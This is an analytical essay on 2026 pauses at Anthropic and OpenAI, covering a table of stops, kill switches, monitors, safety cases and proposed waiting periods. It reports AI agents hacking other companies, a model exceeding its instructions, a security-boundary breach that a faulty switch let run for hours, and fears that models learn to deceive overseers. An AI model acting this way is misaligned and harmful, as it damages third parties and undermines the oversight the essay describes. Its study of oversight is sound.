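| After harm | Anthropic pauses cyber evaluations | Brief for its own tests, longer for outside ones | Reactive |
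| After harm | Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Several weeks | Reactive |
| After a breach with no reported harm | OpenAI halts its most capable models | 11 days | Reactive |
| On a preset threshold | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | Up to 25 days | Calculative |
| On a warning | Anthropic discards part of a training run | Three days of training | Proactive |
| On a warning | Anthropic freezes its training environments | About a month | Proactive |
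| On a warning | Anthropic moves 150 engineers | April to early summer | Proactive |
| On a warning | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Still on hold on 18 November | Proactive |
| On a warning | Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | Proactive |

Five of the ten episodes began with a warning, a better record than the summer's headlines suggested, although two of those five came after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's longest hold might also count as a response to a warning. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

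All three warnings that led to a stop before July were at Anthropic. OpenAI's four stops all came after the Hugging Face attack, although in July it also described returning a model to internal use after an earlier pause. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI's leaders would have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on the same evidence in June.

Some of the labels are debatable. OpenAI gave both the attack and the doubts about Astra as reasons for slowing down in August. If GPT-6.1 Astra simply missed a pass mark that OpenAI had set in advance, that decision was calculative. A generative company would also stop after an accident, so the reactive entries don't count against the labs, but they are weak evidence of whether conviction made a difference.

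The Astra pause shows another way conviction can create slack. OpenAI published the rule behind the pause in April 2025, almost 16 months before it was needed. The people who wrote it presumably feared a model like Astra. By August 2026, nobody had to persuade a vice-president that a vague worry justified a delay, because the rule already required one. The rule also favored caution under uncertainty, since OpenAI slowed down when it couldn't rule the danger out. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, NASA's managers decided to go ahead even though they couldn't rule the danger out. Anthropic's promise to pause could have worked like OpenAI's rule, but in February 2026 the company made it conditional on its lead over competitors.

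### Would any company have stopped?

Perhaps staff had long wanted to slow down and the Hugging Face attack gave them the chance. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the attack began a broader shift in how labs thought about scaling safely. In the same report, Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, described real concern among researchers because the problem was older and more widespread than they first thought.

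OpenAI's leaders also seemed ready to accept an open-ended delay. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president for research and safety, said people would be unable to continue their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. If most staff had been sceptical about catastrophic AI risk, they might have spent those weeks arguing that the attack was a freak event.

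The other explanation is that conviction hardly mattered. When a company's software breaks into another business, the company has to stop it, whatever its engineers think about extinction. The victim can sue, and customers may worry that the same will happen to them. California and the European Union had also imposed duties to assess and reduce catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out these duties for its deployed models and, in some cases, internal ones. The work done during the pauses was also partly ordinary security, because thieves may be able to use the same gaps that let a model escape.

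Google's record suggests that the pressure on companies was not irresistible. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini AI hacked three companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this in September after The Wall Street Journal enquired. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, so a similar incident didn't force it into a long public halt. But Google may have paused work without announcing it. Leaders at Google DeepMind also talk about extreme risks, so Google is a poor example of a company without conviction.

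The early stops are much better evidence than the late ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a convinced company stops after 95% of harmful incidents and an ordinary company after 90%. Four such stops make conviction more likely by a factor of only

(0.95 / 0.90)⁴ ≈ 1.24

If a company convinced of catastrophic AI risk stops in response to 30% of early warnings and an ordinary company stops in response to 10%, one such stop triples the odds that a company is convinced.

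Even the early stops mostly have a business explanation. The April security campaign protected customer data and some very valuable files, and the delay to pretraining also protected Anthropic's property. A model that exceeds its instructions, as GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did, would annoy customers as well as worry safety researchers.

Anthropic's alarm about accidentally training a model on its written reasoning is harder to explain that way. No customer was likely to complain, and the model might even have seemed better behaved. Staff had reason to treat the accident as serious only if they worried that a model could learn to deceive the people overseeing it. Their belief in this risk probably affected what they noticed, and it helped persuade the company to spend a month on repairs.

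Anthropic acknowledges that its spring effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the incidents it reported in July happened. It had given a great deal of slack to its own systems but much less to other people's tests of its models. Human reviewers had also dismissed some of the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training. They may have been right to distrust a noisy monitor in general, but like the evaluator, they had an odd result and a harmless explanation at hand. They were also receiving more warnings than people could deal with.

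### After work resumed

A halt in training postpones a deadline but doesn't give safety staff free time. They were probably busiest during the pauses, because someone had to build the new controls. OpenAI described the work as substantial and wrote that it had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The evaluator might even have found August harder than an ordinary month, because both labs switched off hacking tests, among other things. But OpenAI gave safety and alignment jobs priority when it moved work to its more secure systems, so hers would have been among the first to move.

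Work returned quickly to its old pace in some respects. OpenAI's two general halts lasted 14 and 11 days, or 18% of the 140 days from the end of the Hugging Face attack on 13 July to the end of November, and neither covered all of its work. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong post from around the start of September, judges that neither company had fully paused but that both had paused substantial parts of their work. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and the next breach came 23 days later.

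That breach was an early test of OpenAI's new August rule. Under the rule, OpenAI's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams about a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This is very close to the right the evaluator needs, because doubt is enough to stop the work.

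In September the monitor caught the model and a person acknowledged the alert. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, which is five times the half-hour limit.

OpenAI's staff had every reason to take an alert seriously, because their company's agents had attacked another firm only two months earlier. More fear would hardly have helped them. They had a rule that was about a month old and a switch that didn't work. Carrier sailors, by contrast, knew exactly when they could stop flight operations and practised for months on a moving deck.

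In November OpenAI fixed the switch by introducing Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction. If the system fails, it blocks every job. Raj (2026) adds in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case, a written argument with evidence that the work is safe enough to run. At the end of September OpenAI was still calling safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

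The requirements OpenAI published on 18 November go further. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI acknowledges that the requirements "slow the pace of model releases". They are the best evidence that some of the year's slack will last, because they apply even when there has been no recent accident. But OpenAI writes only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and neither the reviews nor Control Room clearly gives an individual evaluator the right to hold a launch because of one strange score.

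Reviews can also use up the slack they are meant to protect. Suppose six reviewers each have 30 hours a week, and 60 safety cases arrive that take three hours each, filling all 180 hours. If one odd result takes 30 hours to investigate, ten cases have to wait until the following week, and the reviewers will have to explain the delay to ten research teams. The reviewers would need spare hours of their own to investigate odd results properly.

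Computing power raises the same problem. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't bill customers for this. This is a serious and lasting expense, but the processors it pays for are running the monitors, so they aren't free for a re-run.

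At Anthropic, most of the reassigned teams met their conditions and could go back to their old work. That was sensible management, but it means the extra staff in the spring were temporary. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) describes another transfer of more than 100 specialists to security around the pretraining delay. This Russian-language report is weaker evidence than the company's own post, but if it is accurate, Anthropic was moving staff from other work again within months.

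Its most promising change is a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, nobody may use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. The evaluator, who needs four days, would therefore have two weeks to study a new model before anyone used it to help build the next one. However, the rule doesn't delay a public launch, and Amodei calls it an experiment. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety work.

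### Time that rivals would have to share

Amodei and Pachocki both think one lab can't create enough slack alone. Anthropic's August post distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from field-wide rules that prevent a race to the bottom. Pachocki, who signed the employee letter on pacing, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", as Axios reports in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

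Shared limits would let a lab take time to study a new model without losing its lead. If a lab that is eight weeks ahead of its rival waits twelve weeks alone, it ends up four weeks behind. If both labs wait, it keeps its eight-week lead and both get the twelve weeks. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this time would matter even if AI did most of the safety research, because the work at each stage still has to finish before the next stage begins.

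In September Amodei proposed three steps towards this. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* summarises them as independent evaluators inside the labs, coordination among labs in democracies, and eventually some coordination that includes China. In November he asked Congress to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. He also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

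Competition with China is the most serious objection to waiting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that America couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If labs built two generations of models a year and waited 90 days after each, they would wait about six months in every year. If each day of waiting set them back a full day, a six-month lead would be gone within a year. The actual delay should be shorter, because labs could go on using their older models for research, selling products and testing the new model.

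AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* replies that limits in America would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. It suggests starting with domestic rules, then trying to extend them abroad. The argument is plausible while Chinese labs depend on American progress, but weaker if they learn to advance without it.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, worries more about the regulator. He complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it, and says that large labs with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. The risk is real, though a fixed waiting period gives officials less room to do favours than case-by-case permission would.

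The labs' conduct has also drawn criticism. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. The newsletter thezvi finds that the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit haven't received the full employee-like access the companies described, partly because the labs want to protect their intellectual property. Neither the US nor the Chinese government was keen in September. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese development.

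Until governments agree, the labs have only the slack they make for themselves, but events in 2026 showed that they can make more than their leaders' arguments imply. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months, put off a training run for at least six weeks, and still completed the largest stock-market listing on record. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved. Anthropic may have lost a good part of its lead by waiting, but the holds didn't ruin the company.

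A legal waiting period wouldn't automatically help the evaluator either. A lab could fill all 90 days with scheduled tests. If she then had an odd result with two days left, her colleague would be busy and she would have no processors to investigate it.
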